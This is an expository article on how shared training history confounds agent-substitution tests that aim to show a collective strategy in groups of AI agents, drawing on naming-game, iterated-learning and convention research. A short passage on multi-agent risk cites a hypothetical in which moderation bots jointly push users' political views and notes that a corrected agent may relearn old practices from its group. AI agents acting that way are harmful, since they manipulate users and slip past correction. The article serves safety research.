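# Shared training history as a confound when agents are replaced to test for a collective strategy

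## How replacing agents is meant to reveal a collective strategy

In an agent-substitution test, a researcher replaces members of a group of AI agents and checks whether a behaviour of the group persists. The test is meant to show whether newcomers pick up the behaviour after they join, which would make it a property of the group, or whether each member brings it from training. If the behaviour outlasts the agents who started it, the group seems the better explanation. However, substitutes often come from the same training run or model family as the agents they replace, so they may behave alike for reasons unrelated to the group.

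### Groups that outlast their members

The test builds on the everyday view that a group stays the same group when its members change. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, gives the example of a philosophy journal's editorial board, which people would ordinarily consider the same board after one editor retires and another takes the seat. Philosophers disagree about whether this view is right. Those who identify a group with its members are inclined to count the board after the retirement as a different group. Structuralists hold that the board survives because its roles and relations survive, whoever fills the roles.

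An experimenter turns the structuralist intuition into a measurement. Suppose an editorial board keeps rejecting a certain kind of paper after all its original editors have left. Something that stayed behind, such as written guidelines or habits that older editors passed on, then explains the rejections better than the original editors' personal tastes do. Because the board could have dropped the practice and still been the same board, the experimenter assumes that the group persists and measures whether the behaviour does.

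Lasagni points out that some groups have members they cannot lose. Fans of Florence and the Machine accepted a new line-up behind the singer, but would be unlikely to accept the band without Florence Welch. Likewise, if one AI agent hands out the templates that all the others use, removing it may end a practice that did depend on how the group was organised. If a behaviour stops after a replacement, that is therefore weak evidence that the group never had a strategy.

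### Why the location matters for safety

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, lists "emergent agency" among its risk factors. The term refers to capabilities or goals that appear in a collective but not in any of its parts taken separately. The survey's model case is a termite colony. It makes little sense to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, yet that goal predicts the colony's behavior very well. The survey also describes a hypothetical set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only filters disliked content or raises engagement, but together they push users' political views in one direction.

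Most safety tools work on one model at a time. Hammond and colleagues warn that interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computations, may not carry over easily to goals that exist only at the level of the group. Retraining could fail in a similar way if a developer corrects one agent and returns it to the group, where it relearns the old practice from the other agents' messages. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. Clearing the group's shared files will not remove a habit that every copy of a model has from training.

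Hammond and colleagues called their discussion of AI groups with goals of their own speculative, and knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents. There is firmer evidence for group-level bias. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that groups of language-model agents can lean towards one of two options even when agents tested alone show no preference between them. They concluded that developers must test alignment at the group level too.

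### What exactly gets replaced

A language-model agent has several parts, and an engineer can change them one at a time. The central part is the model, whose weights are the numbers that training adjusts. On its own, the model takes in text, outputs text and keeps nothing between calls. The software around it supplies a system prompt (standing instructions), tools such as a file system or web search, and a memory of earlier events. Engineers often call this software the harness, as does UNU's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026). The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the loop that runs the model from the instructions and formats the model works with, but notes that many products use one word for both.

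"Replacing an agent" can therefore mean loading new weights behind the old prompt and memory, clearing only the memory, rewriting the prompt, or replacing the whole agent. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent named Ada for which the first option would be simple. Ada runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but its values, manner of speaking and session memories are stored in documents outside the model, and its designers consider this setup independent of any particular model. With different weights, Ada would keep its memories as an existing member but count as a newcomer in terms of training.

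Changing an agent's prompt can also change which character it plays without anyone noticing. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), the system prompt gave agents a persona. When the prompt stopped asserting that persona, some agents reverted to the model's default identity as an AI assistant, even with fifteen turns of earlier conversation still in their context. Richer conversations sometimes kept the persona going for a while.

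An experimenter who replaces an agent has to report which parts changed, because memory and shared records hold what happened in the group, while weights and prompt hold what the agent brings to it. The easiest replacement to produce is a fresh copy of the same model with the same prompt and an empty memory. That copy has no memory of the group's past but has all of its predecessor's training.

### Dispositions, policies and strategies

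An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it sees and remembers. Hugging Face describes a policy as giving the probability of each possible action in any situation. The agent's weights and prompt determine the rule, and its memory is one of the rule's inputs.

Suppose ten agents write incident reports for one office, and all ten put the recommendation first, the evidence second and the summary last, though nobody asked for that order. They may each have a fixed disposition, a tendency that an agent shows whatever the others do. In that case, each would use the same order working alone with no earlier reports to read.

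They may instead follow a conditional policy, in which an agent's action depends on what other agents have done. For example, each agent might open the shared folder, read the last few reports and copy their layout. The order would then depend on the group's history, meaning these particular agents' past interactions, as recorded in their memories and the folder. If the first report had opened with the summary, all ten might do so today. In this case the odd layout is a collective strategy, which is a stable pattern of group behaviour that newcomers take up because of the group's past or structure, not because they arrived with it.

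The two offices look the same from the outside. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) makes the general point that language-model agents may cooperate in the same way because of shared expectations, calculation or imitation. Replacing an agent is one way to tell such cases apart. An eleventh agent with a different habit, brought in as a replacement, will keep that habit in the first office and lose it in the second.

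### The naming game

Much of the experimental work on conventions among agents uses the naming game, which grew out of simulations by Luc Steels in the 1990s. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, a 2006 paper by Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues, reduced the game to a minimal form. In this version, agents start with empty vocabularies, interact only in pairs and have no central controller, yet they end up with a common word.

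In the version that Ashery and colleagues built for language models, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chooses a name from the same list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, each gains 100 points; if not, each loses 50. The prompt shows an agent its last five interactions, including its own choices, its partners' choices and the results. This memory starts empty, and the prompt contains no mention of a wider population. The points therefore reward only agreement with the current partner. Even so, the population settled on a single letter with all four models they tried.

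With a memory this short, researchers can write a policy as a table that lists the probability of each word for every possible memory. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses tables from four models in place of live queries and closely reproduces the live models' behaviour. Ashery and colleagues published part of such a table for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, choosing between the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. It chose M 99.0% of the time after one successful match on M, and 0.3% of the time after one successful match on Q. The policy is conditional because a single past event almost completely determines the choice, while the weights and instructions stay the same.

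The same researchers also built "committed" agents, which produced the same letter in every interaction regardless of what had happened before, to test how firmly a convention holds. The letter that ordinary agents converge on depends instead on who met whom and what they chose. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), whose agents play by similar rules, therefore treats a convention as a property of the population and not of any agent in it.

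### The steps of the test

An agent-substitution test involves five decisions, and each of them affects what a positive result can mean.

1. Identify the behaviour. It should be something that could easily have been otherwise, like the layout of a report or the letter in a naming game. If one option is plainly better than the rest, newcomers may choose it on its merits, and its survival reveals little about the group.
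2. Choose how many members to replace, and which. Turnover, the replacement of members over time, is complete when no original member is left. An agent with a special role, such as the one that hands out templates, deserves a separate trial.
3. Choose the substitutes. Their weights and prompts determine what they would do without any influence from the group.
4. Decide what carries over. Newcomers might meet old members, read the shared folder, inherit a predecessor's memory or get none of these. If the experimenter replaces everyone at once and also erases all records, no group history remains, and a behaviour that survives must come from the new agents or from the task.
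5. Measure, both before and after. The measurements should cover the group's behaviour as well as what each substitute does alone, before it has met anyone.

Asking agents about their expectations can change how the group behaves. Muralidharan and colleagues had groups of four agents play a public goods game, in which each agent decides how much of an endowment of 10 to put into a common pot. After each round they privately asked every agent what contribution it thought was typical and what it thought was acceptable. The answers help distinguish a shared expectation from habits that happen to coincide. But the answers also went back into the agents' later prompts, and contributions rose by between 0.58 and 1.39 points depending on the model. A researcher who starts asking such questions only after replacing agents could mistake their effect for that of the newcomers.

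### Why one swap proves little

If one of the ten report writers is replaced, the other nine still put the recommendation first. The office's rate therefore can't fall below 90%, and the drop would be even smaller in a larger office, so the test passes whatever the newcomer does.

A similar result holds in the naming game. With N agents paired at random, each agent takes part in 2/N of the interactions. If a newcomer never matched anyone and the others kept matching each other, the success rate would be 1 − 2/N, or about 92% for 24 agents and 99% for 200. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* counts a population as having reached consensus once its success rate passes 98%, so a randomly paired population of 200 could include a newcomer that never learned the convention and still count as having reached consensus.

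A single newcomer that refuses to adopt a convention is usually not enough to overturn it. When Ashery and colleagues added such committed agents to populations that had already settled on a letter, the share needed to overturn it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. In a population of 48, 2% is about one agent, so a lone substitute can occasionally tip a whole group. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned the weaker of the two letters even with no committed agents present. An experimenter therefore also needs a comparison group in which no agents are replaced, since a convention may be about to collapse anyway.

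Complete turnover is far more demanding, because if members leave one by one, the behaviour has to pass from old members to newcomers, and from them to later newcomers who never met a founder. Steels and Kaplan ran this experiment in *Spontaneous Lexicon Change* (1998), using simulated agents that played an early version of the naming game, in which a speaker names an object and a hearer has to work out which one it is. Twenty agents first developed shared words for ten objects. Then a new agent replaced an existing one every 200 games, so each agent played about twenty games on average between replacements. Newcomers started with no words, and success dipped when they arrived and recovered as they learned the vocabulary. By the end of the run the population had turned over five times, and the words were still the same.

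The dip matters as much as the recovery because it confirms that the newcomers did not already have the words when they arrived. Without that knowledge, even complete turnover proves little. Ten new report writers who all arrived with the recommendation-first habit would preserve the office's layout without learning it from anyone. Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) followed communities of AI agents over 18 weeks and found some whose members' language grew more alike. However, none of these communities showed significant convergence among agents active for at least ten of those weeks. A change in who was taking part is the likelier explanation, since agents that were adapting to their community should have converged most when they stayed longest.

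The test should therefore measure how much the newcomer's own behavior changes. If an agent uses the odd layout in 95% of its reports when working alone and in 97% after a month in the office, the office has had almost no effect. A rise from 5% to 97% would be strong evidence of group influence. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such a rise. It conjectures that new members of a population will adopt its existing norms because they observe which actions meet with approval and which with disapproval.

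A recent experiment with language models shows that the starting rate matters. In *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents debated and then voted on whether to cooperate with a rival team. Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, and including one teammate trained to argue for cooperation raised this to 62.2%. Once teams with trained members had reached stable, high cooperation, the researchers replaced all the trained agents with unmodified ones. Cooperation persisted under some descriptions of the game and collapsed under others.

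Where cooperation persisted, the group's past is a plausible cause because teams of unmodified Qwen agents started with a low cooperation rate, provided the rate was also low under that description. With other substitutes, the same outcome would have been much weaker evidence. Teams of unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B agents cooperated in 62% to 70% of rounds without ever having a trained teammate, so a team filled with them could have seemed to keep a norm that its new members never learned.

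## How shared training history spoils the inference

To see why substitutes like the LLaMA teams can mislead a researcher, it helps to write out the reasoning behind the test:

1. The group showed the behaviour before the replacements and still shows it afterwards.
2. The members have changed.
3. So the behaviour does not depend on the members.
4. So it belongs to the group.

### New individuals, old policies

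The weak point in the inference is the claim that the members have changed. This can mean that the agents are different individuals or that they have different policies, and the conclusion follows only if the policies differ. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy that has the same weights and prompt changes the individual but not the policy.

A group's behaviour depends on its members' policies, its history and the task. To find out whether the policies matter, an experimenter has to vary them and hold the rest constant. Replacing agents with copies doesn't vary the policies, so the behaviour would persist even if it depended only on them.

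Suppose ten copies of a chess engine play for one club, and all ten open by moving the pawn in front of the queen's bishop. The club deletes them and installs ten fresh copies, which all open with the same move. Each copy plays the move because the program rates it highest, and would do so even if it had never belonged to a club, so nobody would conclude that the club has a tradition. The first two steps of the argument are true here in the ordinary sense of the words, but the conclusion is false.

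The mistake is easy to spot with chess engines because they don't learn openings from their clubmates. Language-model agents do read each other's messages and may well copy them, so either copying or shared training could plausibly explain why a strategy survives replacement. Human groups have a milder version of this problem, because people with the same training still differ in many ways, while copies of a model have identical weights. For example, if a journal's old and new editors all studied under one professor, the journal may keep rejecting the same kinds of papers because the professor taught them all the same taste.

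Replacing agents with copies is still informative if the behaviour disappears, because something in the old agents' memories was probably sustaining it. If the behaviour survives, the researcher can't tell whether the copies learned it or arrived with it. A shared policy also doesn't rule out a convention, since identical agents can hold a real one if their policy responds to what others have done.

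### Degrees of shared training

Copies are the extreme case. The table below runs from the closest relation between an old agent and its substitute to the most distant.

| Relation | What the two agents share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | The whole policy, if the prompt is also the same | Memory, and chance in generating outputs |
| Checkpoints of one run (snapshots saved at different times) | The starting weights and everything learned up to the earlier snapshot | Whatever later training changed |
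| Same recipe, another random seed | Data, architecture and training method | Starting weights, order of the data, and habits that chance decided |
| Fine-tunes of one base model | All of the base model's training | The later training that adapts the model to a job or a style |
| One model family | The developer's methods and often much of the data | Size, version and some of the data |
| Different developers | Much public text, and sometimes text that other developers' models wrote | Most other things |

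The order is only rough, because a habit survives substitution if both agents share the training stage that produced it. An arbitrary preference for one letter over another may come from chance events early in training, and could then differ between two runs of the same recipe. A preference learned from public web text may appear in rival companies' models.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) show how strong the effect of identical weights can be. They had two agents debate a controversial topic for 20 turns and compared the meaning of the replies numerically. When both agents ran on the same model, the debates ended in a region typical of that model. Selected debates ended in comparable regions when repeated with three random seeds, and models still separated into their own regions when neither agent had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping also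 cite Anthropic's finding that in over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. An observer who kept replacing the copies might mistake this pattern for a spiritual tradition that the pair maintained.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on fine-tunes and families. Agents passed texts along chains of 50 steps, each rewriting or continuing the text it received. The study compared the base versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning changed the length and difficulty the texts moved towards, but had little effect on their eventual toxicity and positivity. A substitute that differed only in its fine-tuning might therefore break a group's habit of writing at length while leaving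 its cheerful tone intact.

Model family predicted behavior less well than might be expected. Texts from the two Llama models that Perez and colleagues tested tended to split into a positive and a negative cluster, unlike texts from the other models. But of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

The evidence conflicts on whether models from different developers share habits. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared models in games where players can cooperate or defect, and varied the language of the prompt. Arabic prompts produced the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese, and the languages ranked in much the same order for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o. Cultural patterns in the training data are one possible cause. However, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*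 (2026) found that the most cooperative language differed from model to model. The choice of model and that model's response to each language together accounted for most of the variation. Models from different developers can therefore share one habit and differ in another, so researchers need to measure how far supposedly independent models agree.

Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, don't fit neatly into the table. Developers often train a team with shared parameters, which means that one network controls every agent and the agents differ only in their observations and perhaps an identification number. Replacing a member of such a team therefore changes little more than a label.

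Other developers train a population of agents with separate weights by having them play against or alongside each other. Suppose that agents in such a population learned to pass each other on the left in corridors. A researcher then forms a group from some of them and later replaces its members with others from the same population. The newcomers pass on the left immediately. They learned the rule through interaction in a different group during training, and it is now encoded in every agent's weights, so the members brought it to the group under test.

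### What persistence is worth as evidence

A numerical example shows how shared training history weakens the test. Suppose a researcher replaces all ten report writers from the earlier example with fresh copies that can read the old reports, and the odd layout survives. If the layout is a collective strategy, it might have a 0.9 chance of surviving, since newcomers sometimes fail to pick up a practice. If it is a fixed disposition that all the copies share, it might have a 0.95 chance, since their writing varies somewhat at random.

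The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is under the two explanations. Here it is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, where a ratio of 1 would favour neither. A researcher who gave both explanations even odds beforehand should now put the probability of a collective strategy at about 49%. Further successful rounds with copies won't support a collective strategy, because each success is again slightly more likely under the shared disposition.

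Now suppose that all ten substitutes run on one unrelated model, which has a 0.3 chance of having the same disposition. If the old layout came only from the old agents' training, it will persist only if the new model shares that disposition, so the chance of persistence is about 0.3. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises even odds to a probability of 75%.

The test's value therefore depends largely on the chance that a substitute carries the disposition. The ratio is only 1.5 for a fairly close relative with a 0.6 chance, but 18 for an unrelated substitute when 5% of unrelated models have the disposition. A researcher can estimate this chance by testing unrelated models alone.

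If the layout disappears after a swap, that can count for or against a collective strategy, depending on where the substitutes came from. With fresh copies, the probability of disappearance is 0.1 under a collective strategy and 0.05 under a shared disposition, which favours the collective strategy by two to one. With the unrelated model, the probability is 0.1 under a collective strategy and 0.7 under the old agents' disposition, which favours the disposition by seven to one.

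### Why endless turnover does not help

In these calculations, a newcomer either learns the layout or arrives with it. Many newcomers will do some of both, because their training inclines them towards one practice but they are also influenced by what the group does. Turnover may not separate these influences, even when a practice outlasts a hundred generations of members and so seems very unlikely to be an accident of who they were.

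Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a result that goes against this hope. They studied iterated learning, in which each learner learns a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces utterances for the next. The same mathematics applies to any convention that agents hand down this way.

Each learner in their model has a prior, which assigns a probability P(h) to every possible convention h before the learner has observed anything. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it will adopt a convention. It covers everything that makes one convention easier to adopt than another, and for an AI agent that would include its training and its prompt. The learner observes data d from its predecessor and updates by Bayes' rule:

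P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

P(d | h) is the probability that someone who follows h would produce these data, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all conventions, weighted by the prior. The learner then samples a convention from the updated probabilities, so if A has a probability of 80%, the learner adopts it 80% of the time. All learners share the same prior.

The proof begins by supposing that the chain has reached a point where the predecessor holds each convention with exactly its prior probability. The chance that the predecessor produces data d is then P(d), and the newcomer adopts convention h with probability

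Σ P(h | d) P(d), summed over all possible data d.

By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(d | h) P(h). P(h) is the same in every term, and the probabilities P(d | h) of all the data a follower of h could produce add up to 1, so the sum is P(h). The newcomer therefore also holds each convention with its prior probability, and so does every later newcomer.

That shows the chain will stay at the prior once it is there. It will also get there from any starting point, provided that each convention can eventually give way to every other and the chain doesn't simply cycle. This follows from a standard theorem about Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the present one.

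In a simple example, there are two conventions, A and B, and every agent has a prior of 0.7 for A. Each newcomer sees one action by its predecessor. An agent's action matches the convention it follows 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% is noise.

- A newcomer that sees the A action adopts A with probability 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.95.
- A newcomer that sees the B action adopts A with probability 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21.

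Suppose the founder follows B. The first newcomer sees the B action with probability 0.9 and the A action with probability 0.1, so its chance of adopting A is 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.28. Repeating this calculation gives the second row of this table. The third row uses the same calculation but starts with a founder that follows A.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
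| Chance of A if the founder followed B | 0 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Chance of A if the founder followed A | 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The gap between the rows shrinks by about 40% with each generation, so watching for longer weakens the evidence. By the tenth generation, the founder's convention changes the probability of A by less than one percentage point. A researcher who finds A at that point would have been almost exactly as likely to find it if the founder had followed B, even though A in a chain whose founder also followed A will look like a tradition ten generations old.

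Every newcomer in this example does learn from its predecessor. One observed action raises its chance of adopting A from 21% to 95%, which in a single swap would look like strong group influence. But a researcher can establish that newcomers learn and still be wrong to credit the founders with what the group does much later, because in the long run the shared prior determines how often each convention appears.

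The speed depends on how accurately agents pass a convention on. With 2% noise instead of 10%, a chain that starts with B has only a 43% chance of being at A after ten generations, though that chance still approaches 70% as generations continue. With no noise, nobody who follows B ever produces an A action, so the founder's convention lasts forever. The theorem's condition then fails, because neither convention can change into the other.

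### Learners that pick the likeliest convention

The result also depends on learners sampling a convention. Griffiths and Kalish examined learners that always adopt the most probable convention after seeing the data. With the same prior of 0.7 and 10% noise, these learners copy whatever they see, because a single B action makes B the more probable convention. Noise then causes switches equally often in both directions, so the chain settles at 50% for A. The founder's influence still fades, but the final share of A no longer reflects the prior.

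If noise rises above 30%, one B action is too unreliable to outweigh the prior, and every newcomer adopts A whatever it sees. Overlap between the conventions has a similar effect. If A and B prescribe the same action in half of all situations, a newcomer that sees its predecessor act in one of those situations can't tell which convention is in force, so it picks the one it already favours. With 10% noise, Griffiths and Kalish's formula then gives A a long-run share of about 92%. The share is the same for any prior on A above 0.5 and below 0.9, so even a slight bias from training can look like a firm rule.

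### Learning from several members

In a chain, each newcomer learns from one predecessor. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, studied newcomers learning from several members of the previous generation, who may follow different conventions. Each learner heard three utterances with 5% noise, then chose one of two languages by sampling from its posterior. The prior for one of the languages was 0.6. When all three utterances came from one speaker, 60% of a very large population ended up using the favoured language, as Griffiths and Kalish's result predicts. When they came from different speakers, almost the whole population ended up using the same language.

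The favoured language won if it began with more than about 44.65% of the population and lost if it began with less, even though every learner leaned towards it. This happened because learners give extra weight to a majority. With 5% noise, an utterance is 19 times as likely to come from a speaker of the matching language as from a speaker of the other. A newcomer that hears two utterances of one language and one of the other therefore has 19 to 1 evidence for the majority language, although the count is only 2 to 1. Smith's learners had to choose a single language even when the evidence was mixed, and he notes that more sophisticated learners might restore the old result.

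The most important limit on the argument from iterated learning is that, in a group where newcomers deal with many members, old practices can last for a very long time, even when they run against everyone's training. In Steels and Kaplan's experiment, for example, each simulated agent played with many others, and the population kept its words through five complete turnovers. The argument applies more directly when one agent hands a job to the next, as when a coding agent leaves notes for its successor. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes the prediction for such chains as a drift towards what the learners already expect and away from the evidence.

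### Members with different training

All these learners had the same prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, found that mixing agents of different lineages doesn't average out their biases. In their simulations, each learner saw ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and then produced ten for the next learner. One type of learner was weakly inclined towards the rule, and chains of only this type came to follow it 67% of the time. The other type was strongly inclined against the rule, and chains of only that type followed it 9% of the time.

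Chains with equal numbers of both types ended at 27%, well below the average bias of 38%. In these mixed chains, the weakly biased learners fell from 67% to 36%, while the strongly biased learners rose only from 9% to 17.5%, because learners with strong biases need a lot of evidence to change their behaviour. In a more extreme case, 95% of learners had no bias and 5% strongly favoured the rule. The population then followed the rule almost 80% of the time, and adoption was nearly complete when learners picked the most likely option instead of sampling.

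Language models from different lineages also influence each other unequally. Ko and Geiping paired different models and measured how far each moved from its own usual end region towards its partner's, where 0 is no movement and 1 is all the way. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku 0.27. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with mixed models from seven families and found that the stronger model's convention takes over. Larger models stick more firmly to the majority of what is in their memory.

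Humans can also be the more influential side. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of players an invented vocabulary for coloured shapes and let it change as they used it to communicate. Pairs of language models ended up with less varied vocabularies than pairs of humans did. When a human played with a model, the vocabulary was closer to those of the human pairs.

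If a researcher replaces half of a group with agents of another lineage and the old behaviour persists, the remaining members may be less likely to change their behaviour than the newcomers are. This resistance could come from their training just as easily as from the group's past.

### Chains of language models

Only experiments can show whether language models behave like the learners in Griffiths and Kalish's proof. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that the result holds for language models if learning from a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. It also reports that a model's biases grow more slowly, but still grow, when each generation has more text to learn from.

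Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tested this on GPT-4. In one task they told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. They estimated that the lifespan chains settled after two steps and the slowest chains, about film revenues, after eleven. They took the final answers to reflect GPT-4's prior assumptions.

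Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that such a picture can mislead. In the coin task, a model sees how many of ten tosses came up heads and predicts the number in a hundred, and a program draws the next ten tosses from that prediction. GPT-4's chains had drifted towards coins that always land on the same side, which Zhu and Griffiths read as the model's prior. But a model with no such belief that just repeats the proportion it has seen would give the same pattern, because it eventually sees ten heads or ten tails by chance, and every later toss then lands on that side.

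Varying the starting point distinguishes these cases. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o mini's coin chains ended differently depending on where they began, while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same place regardless. On lifespans, every model they tested reached similar answers from every start. The founders' influence can thus last in one model and vanish in another, and the same model can differ between tasks, so researchers can't assume either outcome in advance for a group of language-model agents.

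For free-form text, the starting point usually loses influence. Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the initial text. If the line has intercept I and a slope s between −1 and 1, repeatedly starting a new chain from the previous chain's final text brings the property to I / (1 − s), whatever its initial value. A slope near 0 means that the first text hardly matters. Every combination of model, task and property had such an end point, which differed between models. The pull toward it was strongest when agents had the most freedom, such as when they continued a text rather than rephrasing it. Loosely specified group habits, such as a tone or a style of argument, are therefore especially likely to reflect training.

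Transmission across generations sometimes strengthens an initial preference. In a simulation in *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026), a language model initially favored subject-before-verb order in 92% of cases. Passing its output probabilities through ten generations raised this to 99.8%, and the other order had almost vanished by the fifth. An observer who saw only the final generation would find a nearly exceptionless rule that no single agent had at the beginning, although the model already favored that order.

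This kind of narrowing may not even require interaction. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk without a set topic for 1,000 rounds, in 15 separate runs with five models. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it began, and separate runs stayed fairly close to each other. Mixing model families did not reliably restore variety. When a single model responded to its own earlier output, its movement away from the starting point slowed in much the same way as the groups' did.

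## When identical agents can still hold a group convention

A group of agents with identical policies can still have a strategy of its own if the shared policy is conditional. A single conditional policy can support several stable patterns of behaviour, and the group's history may determine which one the members follow. If the agents have only fixed dispositions, the group has no strategy of its own. Shared training explains many cases in which a convention survives replacement, but an experimenter can't dismiss every convention in a group of copies without running a test.

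### One policy, two sides of the road

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention notes that everyone eats, sleeps and breathes, yet these are not conventions, while driving on the right in the United States is one. Americans could drive on the left just as well if they all did. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention as behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing, meaning that each person does best to conform as long as everyone else does. Conventions often grow out of accumulated precedents when more than one self-enforcing pattern is possible, as Young illustrates with the history of which side of the road Europeans drive on.

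A British driver who leaves the ferry in Calais switches to driving on the right, and a French driver who arrives in Dover switches to the left. Both could be following the same policy of driving on the side that the local traffic uses.

A small model shows how identical drivers can end up with opposite habits. Suppose that every driver in a large town remembers three randomly chosen cars from the day before and keeps to the side that most of them used. If a share p of drivers kept left yesterday, the chance that a driver keeps left today is

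p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is the chance that at least two of the three remembered cars kept left. The first two rows of the table follow two towns with this policy. In the third town, drivers have a different policy and keep left only if all three remembered cars did, so the share falls from p to p³ each day.

| Share keeping left | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
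| Majority policy, start at 60% | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Majority policy, start at 40% | 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| All-three policy, start at 99% | 99% | 97% | 91% | 76% | 44% | 9% |

Drivers in the first two towns are identical, and only their early traffic differed. If an experimenter replaces all of them one at a time with fresh copies, each copy learns from the cars around it, and both towns keep their side of the road. The old and new drivers have the same policy, yet each town's habit survives because of the town's past. An experimenter who saw only the town that keeps left could not rule out that its drivers were designed to do so, but seeing identical drivers with the opposite habit in the other town rules this out.

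Drivers in the third town also respond to one another, but their policy has only one stable outcome. If every driver kept left, they would all continue to, but a few exceptions would send the whole town to the right. Showing that agents react to each other is therefore not enough to show that history selected their convention. Their shared policy must also be able to sustain a different convention.

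### Conventions among copies of one model

The naming-game experiments of Ashery and colleagues used populations of copies, so they test whether language models behave like the drivers in the first two towns. Groups of 24 agreed on one letter, and so did groups of up to 200 agents and groups with as many as 26 letters to choose from. In a typical run, several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over.

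Each run's history of chance meetings influenced which letter won, so separate runs of the same model could settle on different letters. Some letters still won much more often than others.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their past interactions had almost no influence on the outcome. Populations systematically settled on "A" because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it before they had met anyone, so copies that never interacted would mostly have agreed too. For their main trials, the researchers used ten letters without "A". With those letters, Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference in their first choices, but the two newer Llama models did.

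The clearest evidence for several stable outcomes comes from the trials with committed agents. Before adding those agents, the researchers filled every ordinary agent's memory with successful matches on one letter in some trials and on the other letter in the rest. Llama-3.1 populations drifted away from the weaker letter on their own, but populations of the other models needed committed agents to move them off either letter. So copies of the same model with the same prompt can hold opposite conventions when only their memories differ.

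Agents with identical training can also follow different conventions within one population, depending on their position in the network. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) put sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks in which each agent could play with only three neighbours. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model chose about evenly among ten letters. Yet in networks with separate clusters, agents in different clusters often settled on different letters and kept them.

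Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also looked for a rule that would predict the agents' choices. One candidate was fictitious play, in which a player expects partners to act as they have acted recently and chooses the best response. If a letter made up a share b of partners' recent choices, its expected payoff is

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50,

so the best choice is the letter that partners used most. The other candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a player repeats whatever has earned it the most on average. Fictitious play described the agents well, which suggests that they were responding to what others did and not just repeating their own successes. That is close to the policy of the drivers in the first two towns.

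### Do the models just remember the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the conventions Ashery and colleagues reported may only reproduce a known result. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so an agent might recognise the game and behave as the literature says players behave. If so, training that every member shares would explain an outcome that seems social.

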